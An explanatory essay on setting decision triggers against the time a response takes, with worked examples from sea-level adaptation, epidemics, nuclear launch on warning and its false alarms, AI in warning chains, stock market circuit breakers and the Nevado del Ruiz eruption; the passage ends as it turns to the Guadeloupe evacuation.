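# Decision triggers and the time to act on catastrophic risks, fast and slow

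## Comparing the time a harm takes with the time a response takes

A decision trigger is an observation that people have agreed in advance will require a named actor to take a specified action. For example, a town might agree that the mayor will order an evacuation once the river passes a certain mark. In conservation, *How practitioners integrate decision triggers with existing metrics in conservation monitoring*, by Foster, O'Loughlin and colleagues, defines decision triggers as thresholds in monitored variables that show managers when to step in, before an ecosystem changes for the worse. The glossary of the NSW Government's *Setting trigger points for evidence-based threatened species management* pairs each trigger point, such as a population size, with a predefined intervention. Humanitarian agencies use triggers to release money. Anticipation Hub's *Triggers*, a guide for organisations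 that act ahead of disasters, describes regional forecast thresholds that release funds before a disaster strikes, in some cases automatically.

People agree on triggers beforehand because they otherwise tend to wait for the damage before acting. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, observe that decision makers start adapting after an extreme event, when losses are plain and affected communities are pressing for action. By then it may be too late. A trigger prevents harm only if the action takes effect before the harm occurs, so choosing one requires comparing how long the harm takes to arrive with how long the response takes to work.

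The comparison matters most for harms from which there may be no recovery. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster risk office, describes global catastrophic risks as events that governments and the private sector together could not control. The usual threshold is the death of at least 10% of the world's population, which the briefing acknowledges is arbitrary. COVID-19, by comparison, killed around 0.1%. The features the briefing lists as common to these hazards include exponential growth, over both short and long periods, and an ability to bypass established means of response. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written at RAND for the US government, separates acute risks such as nuclear war and pandemics from slower-moving ones such as the disruption of social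 and economic systems. A fast-onset harm leaves little time between its first clear sign and its full effect. A slow-onset harm builds up over months, years or decades, often without a distinct starting event.

### Indicator, trigger and limit

An indicator is the quantity that someone watches to know whether a trigger has been reached. The limit is the level of harm, or of its cause, that the indicator must not reach, and the trigger lies somewhere short of it. Without a trigger, an indicator can climb for years without anyone having to act.

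Stephens and colleagues designed a limit, a trigger and an earlier signal for sea flooding in New Zealand. The limit, which they call an adaptation-threshold, is reached when floods of a height that today has a 1% chance of occurring in any year come about five times in ten years. At that point, the existing defences or settlement pattern are no longer adequate. The trigger also counts five occurrences in ten years, but of a lower flood height, one with a 5% annual chance today. The earlier signal uses a still lower height, with an 18% annual chance, and planners begin preparing the decision when it occurs. In practice, they add, the community would choose the limit.

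They counted moderate floods because the great floods that do the damage are too rare and random to guide decisions. A chance cluster of great floods would trigger adaptation too early, and a chance gap would delay it too long. Average sea level is also a poor guide, because over ten years El Niño and similar cycles raise and lower it enough to confuse the reading. Their design still leaves a good deal to chance. In their modelling, they had high confidence (80%) that the signal would come before the limit, but only medium confidence (50%) that the trigger would.

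To set a trigger, an agency also has to work backwards from the harm. In Anticipation Hub's example, a good forecast gives the amount and timing of rain, but the agency also needs to know how much rain causes a flood, what level of flooding has been disastrous in the past, and where.

### The stages of a response

The response time, R, runs from the moment the indicator passes the trigger to the moment the action has worked. It has five stages. Detection lasts until someone notices that the indicator has passed the trigger. Verification is the time spent checking that the reading is not an instrument fault or a passing fluctuation. Decision is the time someone with authority takes to decide, and mobilisation is the time needed to get people, money, materials and legal powers into place. These four stages make up the time to action. The fifth stage, effect, is the time the action takes to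 work once it has begun, such as the time builders need to finish a wall or a vaccine needs to produce immunity.

Suppose a coastal city needs two years of readings to be sure that its indicator has passed the trigger, three years for expert review, five for politics and funding, five for permits and contracts, and fifteen to build. Its response time is thirty years, and construction takes only half of that. An epidemic response might take fifteen days: five before infections show up in the reports, two to confirm them, two to decide, one to mobilise and five before new restrictions slow the spread.

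Timing starts when the quantity itself passes the trigger, which may be well before anyone reports it. This delay is easy to overlook with slow harms. In the New Zealand design, floods are counted over ten years, so confirming the count can take a good part of a decade, and R includes that time.

The time to harm runs from the first detectable sign to unacceptable or irreversible harm. If it is shorter than the response time, R, the response fails however good the monitoring is. If it is longer, the difference is slack, when people can watch and argue without losing anything.

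### Where the trigger has to stand

The indicator must reach the trigger while at least R remains before the limit. How far below the limit the trigger must be depends on how the harm grows.

With steady growth the arithmetic is short. Let the indicator rise by g each year, let L be the limit, and let T be the trigger. While the response is under way, the indicator climbs by a further gR. To arrive no higher than L it must start no higher than

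T = L − gR.

If the sea rises 5 mm a year and a response takes thirty years, the water will rise 150 mm before the response is complete, so the trigger should be set 150 mm below the limit. If the response takes thirty-five years, the water will be 25 mm above the limit when the defences are ready. If the sea rises 10 mm a year, the same trigger leaves only fifteen years to respond. This matters because scientists project that sea-level rise will accelerate.

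Cases of an infectious disease grow by multiplication. The doubling time, d, is the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. During the response the quantity doubles R/d times, so it ends up 2^(R/d) times as large as it was at the trigger. Setting the result equal to the limit gives

T = L × 2^(−R/d).

If cases double every 3 days and a response takes 15 days, cases will double five times before the response takes effect, a 32-fold increase. The trigger should therefore be set at 1/32 of the limit, or about 3%. If a region's hospitals can cope with 3,200 patients, someone has to order restrictions when there are 100.

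That order is hard to give while 3,100 beds are still free. Even a trigger at half the limit leaves only three days. A delay also does far more harm here than it did for the sea wall. If the response comes three days late, there are twice as many patients as the hospitals can take, and if it comes six days late, there are four times as many. Misjudging the doubling time does similar harm.

A trigger also has to be large enough to detect and to tell from ordinary fluctuation. If a response takes 60 days and the harm doubles every 3 days, the formula gives a trigger of about a millionth of the limit, which for those hospitals is a small fraction of one patient. If D is the smallest detectable level, the time to harm is (L − D)/g under steady growth and d × log₂(L/D) under doubling. If doctors can first recognise the outbreak at 10 patients, the hospitals have about 25 days, which is enough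 for a 15-day response but not a 30-day one, whatever trigger the planners set. Using either formula also requires knowing the limit, and for some harms nobody does.

The formulas show why "fast" and "slow" are poor guides to danger: success depends on the harm's speed relative to the response. If a limit is only 100 mm above today's water level, the water rises 5 mm a year and the response takes thirty years, the water will reach the limit in twenty years. The city is already ten years late in starting, though no street has flooded. If forecasters see a storm surge twelve hours ahead and a crew can close the barrier in two, the crew has ten hours to spare, even though the surge is thousands of times faster than the rising sea. Ranking the two by speed would direct effort to the surge when the rising sea needs it more.

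### When the warning is shorter than the response

If the first clear sign of a harm comes ten minutes before it and the response takes forty, no trigger based on the harm itself can start that response in time. The trigger would have to be set at a level the indicator passes before anyone can detect it. The remaining options are to shorten the response by making decisions in advance, keep protection permanently in place, or base the trigger on something that happens earlier.

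Pre-commitment means making the decision before the indicator reaches the trigger, so that only its execution remains. How much it helps depends on which stages take the most time. Suppose the forty minutes consist of five for detection, ten for verification, twenty for the decision and five for mobilisation and effect. Deciding in advance cuts the total to twenty minutes, which is still twice the ten available. To get down to ten, the planners must also give up verification, and then a faulty sensor would trigger the action just as a real threat would. The trade-off is better when there is more time. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, write that many short-term actions, such as evacuation, are possible between a warning and a potential disaster, but that aid organisations regularly fail to use this time. If they agree in advance which forecast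 releases the money, they don't have to spend part of those few days looking for funds.

A pre-commitment has little effect if the actor can abandon it. *Decision making triggers in adaptive management* examined three American plans with triggers: one for salmon in the Columbia River, one for oil and gas development under the Bureau of Land Management, and a habitat conservation plan under the Endangered Species Act. In all three, the power to enforce the triggered actions was limited and depended on which laws applied and how specifically the drafters had written the triggers. The parties also disputed who should run, interpret and pay for the monitoring, and therefore who would decide whether a trigger had been met.

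Standing protection removes the need to respond faster than the harm develops, because it is already working when the harm comes. However, people must pay for it even in years when nothing happens. Willis and colleagues divide the management of catastrophic risks into preventing the event and reducing its consequences. For some hazards, reducing the consequences is nearly the only option. They know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, for example. For nuclear war, their list of ways to improve response and recovery includes stockpiles of food and medical supplies, which must be in place beforehand to help.

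The remaining option is to watch for a precondition, such as heavy rain in the hills, instead of water in the street. An earlier trigger gives the town more time to act but less certainty that a flood is coming. If one heavy rain in five leads to a flood, four activations in five will be false alarms, in which the indicator reached the trigger but the harm would not have come. Whether the town should accept that depends on what the action costs and what the flood would destroy.

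### How sure to be before acting

Weather forecasters have a standard answer to this, the cost-loss rule, whose history goes back to the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it in a few lines. Let C be the cost of protective action and A the loss that the action avoids. (Richardson writes L for the loss; here L is already the limit.) Consider all the occasions on which the probability of the harm is p. Acting costs C every time. Doing nothing costs A whenever the harm comes, which averages out at pA. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pA, so the rule is to act when

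p > C/A.

If protection costs one twentieth of the loss it avoids, acting is justified when the probability of that loss is above 5%. At exactly 5%, nineteen in twenty activations are false alarms on average, and the one loss prevented equals the cost of all twenty. At 10%, eighteen in twenty are false alarms, but the protection saves twice what it costs. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a trigger is badly set, because a good trigger may also produce one when acting costs much less than the harm.

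Low ratios seem to be common. Richardson collects studies that put the ratio at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The ratio depends on the action as well as the harm, so it can make sense to set several triggers for one forecast. A town might check its pumps at a 2% chance of flooding, move hospital patients at 20% and evacuate at 40%. Richardson adds that the probabilities have to be reliable, meaning that events forecast at 5% should happen about one time in twenty. If they don't, and there is a record of past forecasts and outcomes, the forecaster can use it to correct the probabilities.

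Every trigger produces four kinds of outcome: a hit, a false alarm, a miss (harm without activation) and a correct rejection (neither). Lowering the trigger turns some misses into hits, but also some correct rejections into false alarms. Only better information reduces both misses and false alarms. The cost-loss rule picks the trigger with the lowest average expense, which may be the wrong goal for rare disasters. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. A user who wants the lowest expected loss does best with a system that raises the alarm on 8% of harmless days, while one who wants to limit the worst monthly totals does best at 23%. On the curve Stephenson assumes, going from 8% to 23% raises the share of events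 caught from a little under half to about three quarters. The difference between the two users widens as the hazard gets rarer.

The argument against a low threshold is that people stop responding after false alarms. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the probability that anyone acts on a warning. In the notation used here, the expected cost once a warning goes out is qC + (1 − q)pA. If q were constant, a warning would still save money whenever pA exceeded C, so the rule would hold. If false alarms lower q, a forecaster who warns at 5% loses trust that later warnings depend on, and the best threshold rises well above C/A even when acting is cheap. This objection is strongest for public warnings. False alarms don't make a fund that pays out by rule less likely to pay the next time, though its donors may tire of contributing.

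The rule is harder to justify for global catastrophes. Richardson notes that it assumes users can put numbers on costs and losses, and that they care only about their average expense over the long term. The end of a civilisation leaves no long term to average over. The probability is often unknown too. Of the hazards they studied, Willis and colleagues consider the evidence adequate only for asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. The rule can still be used in reverse, to find the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. If the precaution costs a thousandth of the loss, that threshold is 0.1%, and people who could never agree on an estimate may agree on whether the probability is above or below it.

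### When waiting pays

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but decision-makers can usually also wait to learn more. Waiting can be worthwhile only if the information might change the decision and will arrive while at least R remains. If both conditions hold, waiting is worthwhile when the benefit of avoiding a needless action exceeds the losses from delay.

Suppose an action that costs 1 would prevent a loss of 20, and the harm has a 10% probability. Waiting for a finding that settles whether the harm will occur leads to action in one case out of ten, at an average cost of 0.1, so the finding is worth up to 0.9. If waiting also carries a chance w that the response will come too late, the average cost rises to 0.1 × (1 + 19w). This is less than the cost of acting now as long as w is below about 47%. If the loss is 200, the threshold falls to less than 5%. The greater the harm relative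 to the cost of preventing it, the smaller the risk of lateness that is worth accepting in order to learn more.

People sometimes wait for the wrong kind of certainty before acting. The National Research Council's *Informing an Effective Response to Climate Change* (2010) contrasts the framework scientists use to establish a finding with the one needed to decide what to do about it. Scientists typically accept a surprising new phenomenon only at 95% statistical confidence, a standard that worked well for establishing whether the climate was changing. Choosing a response requires a framework that permits action under uncertainty, and the council recommends that managers make decisions repeatedly and revise them as evidence comes in. Statistical confidence of 95% is not the same as a 95% probability of harm, but a planner with a cost-loss ratio of 1 to 20 who waits for scientific proof is still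 using a standard meant for another purpose, and may get that proof with less than R remaining.

When a harm is irreversible, waiting may lose the chance to prevent it, which is a reason to act early on thin evidence. But some responses are irreversible too, as when a government moves a town inland and demolishes the old one. That is a reason to hold back, because the government could learn that the move was unnecessary only after it can no longer be undone. Coastal planners face both problems at once. Haasnoot et al. (2019) see a strong risk of investing too little or too much, and recommend short-term decisions that planners will have little reason to regret and that keep later options open, with monitoring to determine when to go further.

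Small early steps of this kind can also shorten the response. If the city with the thirty-year response reserves the land for its wall and gets the permits now, it might shorten R by five years. With the water rising 5 mm a year, the city's trigger would move 25 mm closer to the limit, which would give the city five more years to find out whether it needs the wall.

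## Missile warnings and stock market halts: decisions within minutes

Since the late 1970s, American war plans have included an option to fire nuclear missiles at an attacker before the first incoming warhead lands. Planners call this launch on warning or launch under attack, terms the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined identically during the Cold War. The trigger is a report from satellites and radars that warheads are on their way. The president then has only a few minutes to decide whether to launch, because a missile from Russia arrives in about half an hour.

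### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would follow a Russian launch. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the land-based missiles that launching on warning is meant to save from destruction.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume and relays the data to warning centres |
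| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
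| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, set the targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil |

The last American missile leaves its silo at minute 27, which leaves at most three minutes of slack. Pre-commitment has already settled nearly everything that people could decide in advance. The war plans exist, the crews hold the codes, and the order is about half the length of a tweet. The remaining seven minutes of deliberation overlap with verification. If the radars don't confirm the attack until minute 15, the president has two minutes left to decide with both kinds of sensor in agreement.

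The president may have little advice to draw on. Senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs join the call only if they connect in time, and Blair notes that they sometimes fail to do so in exercises and real alerts. Those who do join listen in silence unless the president asks for their views.

Other estimates of the president's time to decide are shorter or longer. Robert Gates, a White House aide in the 1970s and later secretary of defense, put it at three to seven minutes in his memoir, quoted in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Blair allows ten minutes from the decision until the last missile has launched, but a 1975 RAND report, summarised by the National Security Archive (2019), had Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after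 the decision. On RAND's figure, the president could wait until about minute 20 to decide.

Warning time also depends on the sensor and where the missile starts. Satellites give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Russia, while the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15. An early radar network gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles fired by submarines off the North American coast, less than the time Blair allows for reaching and briefing the president. He thinks stealthy cruise missiles from such submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

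### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a large Soviet attack appeared on the screens of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. It appeared at the same time at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though neither the president nor the secretary of defense was on board.

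According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD reached its conclusion eight minutes after they appeared. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning. Eight minutes is still a long time, because on Blair's timeline officers with medium or high confidence in the warning would already be calling the president by then.

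According to the documents, software that simulated a Soviet attack passed into the live warning display during a test of NORAD's computers, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported a simpler cause, that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of funds.

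The second alarm, on 3 June 1980, began with a fault in routine messages. NORAD's computers regularly sent the other centres a count of missiles launched, normally 000. That night some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages reported 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, the president's airborne command post taxied into position, and a similar aircraft took off in the Pacific. NORAD launched no fighters this time. Its commanders could call off further action because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

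Investigators blamed a failed 46-cent chip and the design of the message. Three days later the computers generated an almost identical false warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that afternoon, records that some bomber crews again started their engines, but that officers handled the warning without escalating it to a threat assessment conference, the call that brings in senior commanders. According to a Senate report, NORAD had been running its computers to find the fault and had reproduced it. Yet in July Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD couldn't get the suspected circuit to fail again.

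It is less clear who learned of the alarms while they were happening. Gates recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call of 3 June, which supports the later date. But the declassified counts are 1,400 missiles for November and 2 and 200 for June, and neither set matches Gates's figures. Brzezinski may have merged the two alarms in his memory. Hart asked NORAD why nobody had informed the president or the secretary of defense in November.

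There were other false alarms. On 3 October 1979, according to a caption in another National Security Archive posting, a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported them as an attack.

A warning on one screen is weak evidence of an attack, because attacks are rare and faults recur. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once in a thousand years and a serious false alarm once a year, so that only about one warning in a thousand is real. If a second, independent sensor would wrongly agree with one false alarm in ten thousand, agreement between the two raises the odds of an attack to ten to one, which still leaves a 9% chance that the alarm is false. If the second reading isn't independent, it adds almost nothing. In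 November 1979, three command centres saw the same missiles because all three were displaying the same error, and only data from the sensors themselves could expose it.

Brown told Carter to expect another malfunction some day, but he trusted the people in the system to prevent any irreversible step. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought this too optimistic. He argued that officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at that moment or if relations had been very tense. Neither alarm came during an acute confrontation, so they are limited evidence of how the same checks would work in one.

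### Whether to launch on warning

The simplest argument for launching on warning is that missiles in known silos may not survive an attack. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to Eisenhower and later to Kennedy, saw early on that infrared sensors could give enough time to fire the missiles before they were destroyed. Brown argued in 1970 that the Soviets would find an attack risky and unattractive if they expected to hit empty silos, so the option could deter them without ever being used. A directive signed by President Reagan kept this deterrent effect while trying to limit the danger. American policy was to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do, without relying irrevocably on launch on warning.

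Odom objected in 1979 that the warning was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also doubted that the launch would achieve much, because it would strike silos that the Soviets had already emptied and its explosions could destroy American missiles sent in a later wave. He recommended dropping the option from the war plan. Nearly two decades earlier, National Security Council staff had pointed out that commanders could recall bombers that took off on a false warning but couldn't recall a missile.

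Launching on warning also saves no American city, since the incoming warheads land whatever the president does. If an attack has begun, a prompt launch only keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, so that the United States can still use them. If the warning is false, the same launch starts a nuclear war. The cost-loss rule therefore requires near certainty before launching, because the harm from acting wrongly is at least as great as the loss that acting would avoid. A president with two sensors and seven minutes can't be that certain.

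The deterrence argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns what happens before any warning. But an adversary will be uncertain only if the missiles really can launch within minutes, so a government can't keep the deterrent benefit without the risk. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran arms negotiator, called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, which is when a government would feel most pressure to do it. George W. Bush criticised the posture as a candidate and Barack Obama did so as president, but neither changed it.

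### Forces that can wait

If a country's forces can survive an attack, its leaders don't have to decide before the warheads land. McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, reportedly told an air force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure enough survived. He also judged that hardened silos made early warning less important. In Blair's timeline, American submarines and bombers don't depend on a decision by minute 17. The submarines would begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the first explosions, and the bombers would fire or drop their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch.

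This is the standing protection described earlier, and it has a weak point in the chain of command, because surviving submarines are useless if nobody alive can order them to fire. In the 1980s the Soviet Union addressed this problem with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit the order to fire. Since the explosions would have to happen first, a false radar reading alone would not meet the conditions. But Perimeter also left the final decision to a few people and a lot of machinery, which troubled Blair when he learned of it.

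For about half a century, China planned to respond to a nuclear attack only after being struck. Defence24's *Launch on warning* describes how it stored warheads apart from missiles, so a few extra minutes of warning had no value. That is changing, and according to a July 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, China now has the sensors, ready missiles and command chain it needs to launch on warning. But it has only about three early-warning satellites, so losing one could blind the system, and Chinese analysts want more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence. If China adopts launch on warning, it would face the same problem as the United States with less ability to verify an alarm. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese officer, has warned that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers makes false alarms more likely, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards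 for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* recounts.

### Artificial intelligence in the chain of warning

Waiting is safe only while the attacker can't find the forces meant to survive. On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported on its correspondent Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The main worry, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could also cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

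Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* points out that this figure comes from a scenario. It is therefore better evidence of Chinese fears than of American capabilities. Those fears still matter, because a government that expects a very fast first strike has a reason to make its own missiles ready to launch on shorter notice.

Faster warning software could give a president more time to decide. On Blair's timeline, the president starts deliberating at minute 10. If software cut the preceding steps to three minutes and the deadline stayed at minute 17, the president would have fourteen minutes instead of seven. Software couldn't speed up radar confirmation, though, because the missiles must first fly into the radars' view. The danger is that leaders would use the time saved to act sooner instead of checking the warning for longer. If they decided within 90 seconds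 of a launch, they would be acting on satellite data alone.

AI could also introduce new errors. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the *Times* that AI could change the information leaders rely on while humans still make the decision. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

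An American case from the spring of 2026 shows how that can happen, although it involved a ship and no missile warning. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises a CNN report based on people familiar with the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese vessel's cargo, and it wrongly identified the material as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake. They had time to do this because a ship moves slowly. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, stresses that all this took place under direct human supervision.

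The main promise governments have made is to keep a human in control of the decision. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima in 2024 that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but according to the *Times* no official talks followed on AI's role in that decision. In November 2026, after a summit in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow launch by algorithm, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Such promises guard against a machine that fires by itself, but they do less to help a president who has seven minutes to decide and no way to test the convincing summary on the screen.

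### Automatic halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges use rules that halt trading without a human decision. In the United States, a market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in shares based on how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 in the afternoon halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. Computers calculate the published index continuously, so detection, verification and decision take almost no time.

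The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as COVID-19 spread. The index never reached the 13% step. It closed below the 7% trigger level on the first three days, down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%, but recovered on the 18th to close down 5.2%. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so these figures don't show whether the halts helped. They do indicate that a halt does little harm, since investors who still wanted to sell could do so 15 minutes later.

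China's experience was much worse. Under a rule that took effect at the start of January 2016, a 5% fall in its CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, which had lasted four trading days.

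One explanation is that an approaching halt hastens selling. An investor who may need cash that day can normally wait to see whether prices recover. If the market is close to shutting for the day, waiting risks being unable to sell, so the investor sells immediately. Others do the same, and their sales push prices towards the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's thresholds made this effect more likely, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, compared with thirteen points in the United States.

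Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, studied the effect with a mathematical model of a market where two groups of investors disagree about a share's prospects. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. Because the optimists can't adjust their holdings once the market closes, they have to cut their borrowing before a halt. The pessimists' lower valuation then sets the price at the halt. Compared with the same market without a circuit breaker, prices are lower, swing more as they near the threshold, and are more likely to reach it. Neither this simplified model nor two days of trading in an already nervous market can show how much of the Chinese fall the rule caused.

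People react to triggers they know about, unlike a river, which doesn't rise faster because a town has set an evacuation mark. Launch on warning is meant to discourage an attack in this way. But such reactions can also increase the danger. After the June 1980 alarm, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert, setting off a chain reaction. An official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

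### When no human needs to decide

Having a person check a warning means waiting briefly for better information, so the earlier reasoning about waiting applies here too. The trigger should work automatically when needless actions would do less harm, on average, than responding too late to real events because of the check.

A trading halt passes this test easily, because an unneeded one stops trading for only 15 minutes and the exchange can undo it completely by reopening. A missile launch fails it, since an unneeded launch would start a nuclear war and nobody can call the missiles back. Even a short halt can do more harm than it seems to if it changes how people behave beforehand, as China's may have done, so any estimate of the harm from acting has to include how people react to the trigger.

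Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to remove people from a decision, whether the fast system is a missile force or a set of AI agents that act faster than their overseers. Planners can often split the response instead, letting a trigger start the easy, reversible steps while people check before the rest. Strategic Air Command did roughly this in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused a false missile warning. Its crews started their engines and could switch them off again when the sensors showed no missiles.

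## Volcanic unrest: when an evacuation takes days

Before it erupts, a volcano usually shows signs of unrest, such as small earthquakes, rising ground and changes in its gases. Unrest can last for months or years, and it often dies down without an eruption. An eruption can kill people in nearby towns within minutes or hours through pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas, ash and rock, or lahars, which are mudflows that can form when an eruption melts the ice on a summit. Nobody can stop either, so people have to leave before they arrive. Emptying a town takes hours and emptying part of a large city takes days, so officials may have to give the order before they know whether the volcano will erupt.

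### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

In 1845 a mudflow from Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, ran 86 km down the Lagunillas River and killed 1,000 people. It crossed the ground where the town of Armero later stood. By 1985 few people thought of volcanoes as a danger. The National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* describes a Colombian civil defence booklet from that year that covered about a dozen hazards but not volcanoes.

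Climbers began to report earthquakes and plumes of gas in December 1984. In March 1985 a United Nations scientist, John Tomblin, recommended seismographs, a risk map and an emergency plan. The first four seismographs were in place in July, and in August they recorded 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological institute, pointed out that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide. On 11 September a small eruption of steam, ash and rock injured nobody, but it got the government's attention.

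INGEOMINAS finished a preliminary risk map on 7 October and a revised one on 10 November. Both showed mud covering all of Armero if the volcano erupted, and a report issued with the first map put the chance of catastrophic mudflows in an eruption at 100%. But the geologists did not know when the volcano would erupt. On 12 November some of them climbed to the summit to sample gas and saw no clear sign that an explosion was near.

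The next day, ash fell in northern Tolima, the state that includes Armero, before the regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m. The committee asked the police to prepare every station for mudflows and floods along the rivers, and the Red Cross told its field staff to watch low-lying areas. The members then discussed the agenda for a meeting on 15 November to refine their emergency plans. Before they finished, the Red Cross heard by radio that conditions in northern Tolima had returned to normal.

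The volcano erupted that night and melted part of its ice cap. The mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in Armero. As many as 1,800 died near Chinchina, on the other side of the mountain, according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991).

The mud took roughly two and a half hours to reach Armero, which fits the speed of 30 km/h given in Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. At the 60 km/h given in PreventionWeb's *Colombia*, it would have arrived in about half that time. Even then, many people could have walked to higher ground if someone had ordered them to go and they had known the way. The geologist Barry Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, judged that Armero need not have had any victims.

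The delay came in deciding whether to evacuate. At 5 p.m. the committee told the police to prepare, but it had no agreed sign for starting an evacuation. A report of a major eruption could have been that sign. Waiting for one would have been risky on a dark night with poor communications, but it would have spared the town months of evacuation. PreventionWeb records that evacuation orders were not carried out in time, and the National Research Council concluded that Armero's officials never recognised the risk.

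Politicians had also made it harder to warn people. Members of Congress complained that civil defence staff and geologists might scare the public, although the National Academies found no evidence that the warnings had frightened anyone. Voight thought the government had acted responsibly on the whole but would not accept the economic losses or political damage that an early evacuation or a false alarm could bring. He called the catastrophe "a calculated risk". He also blamed a year of delays, because of which the disaster struck two days before the emergency plan was due to be reviewed.

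### Guadeloupe and Pinatubo

Nine years earlier, in 1976, French authorities had accepted the cost that the Colombian government refused. They moved tens of thousands of people away from La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, and kept them away for months. No major eruption followed. The evacuation was a false alarm, but the order may still have been right under the cost-loss rule.

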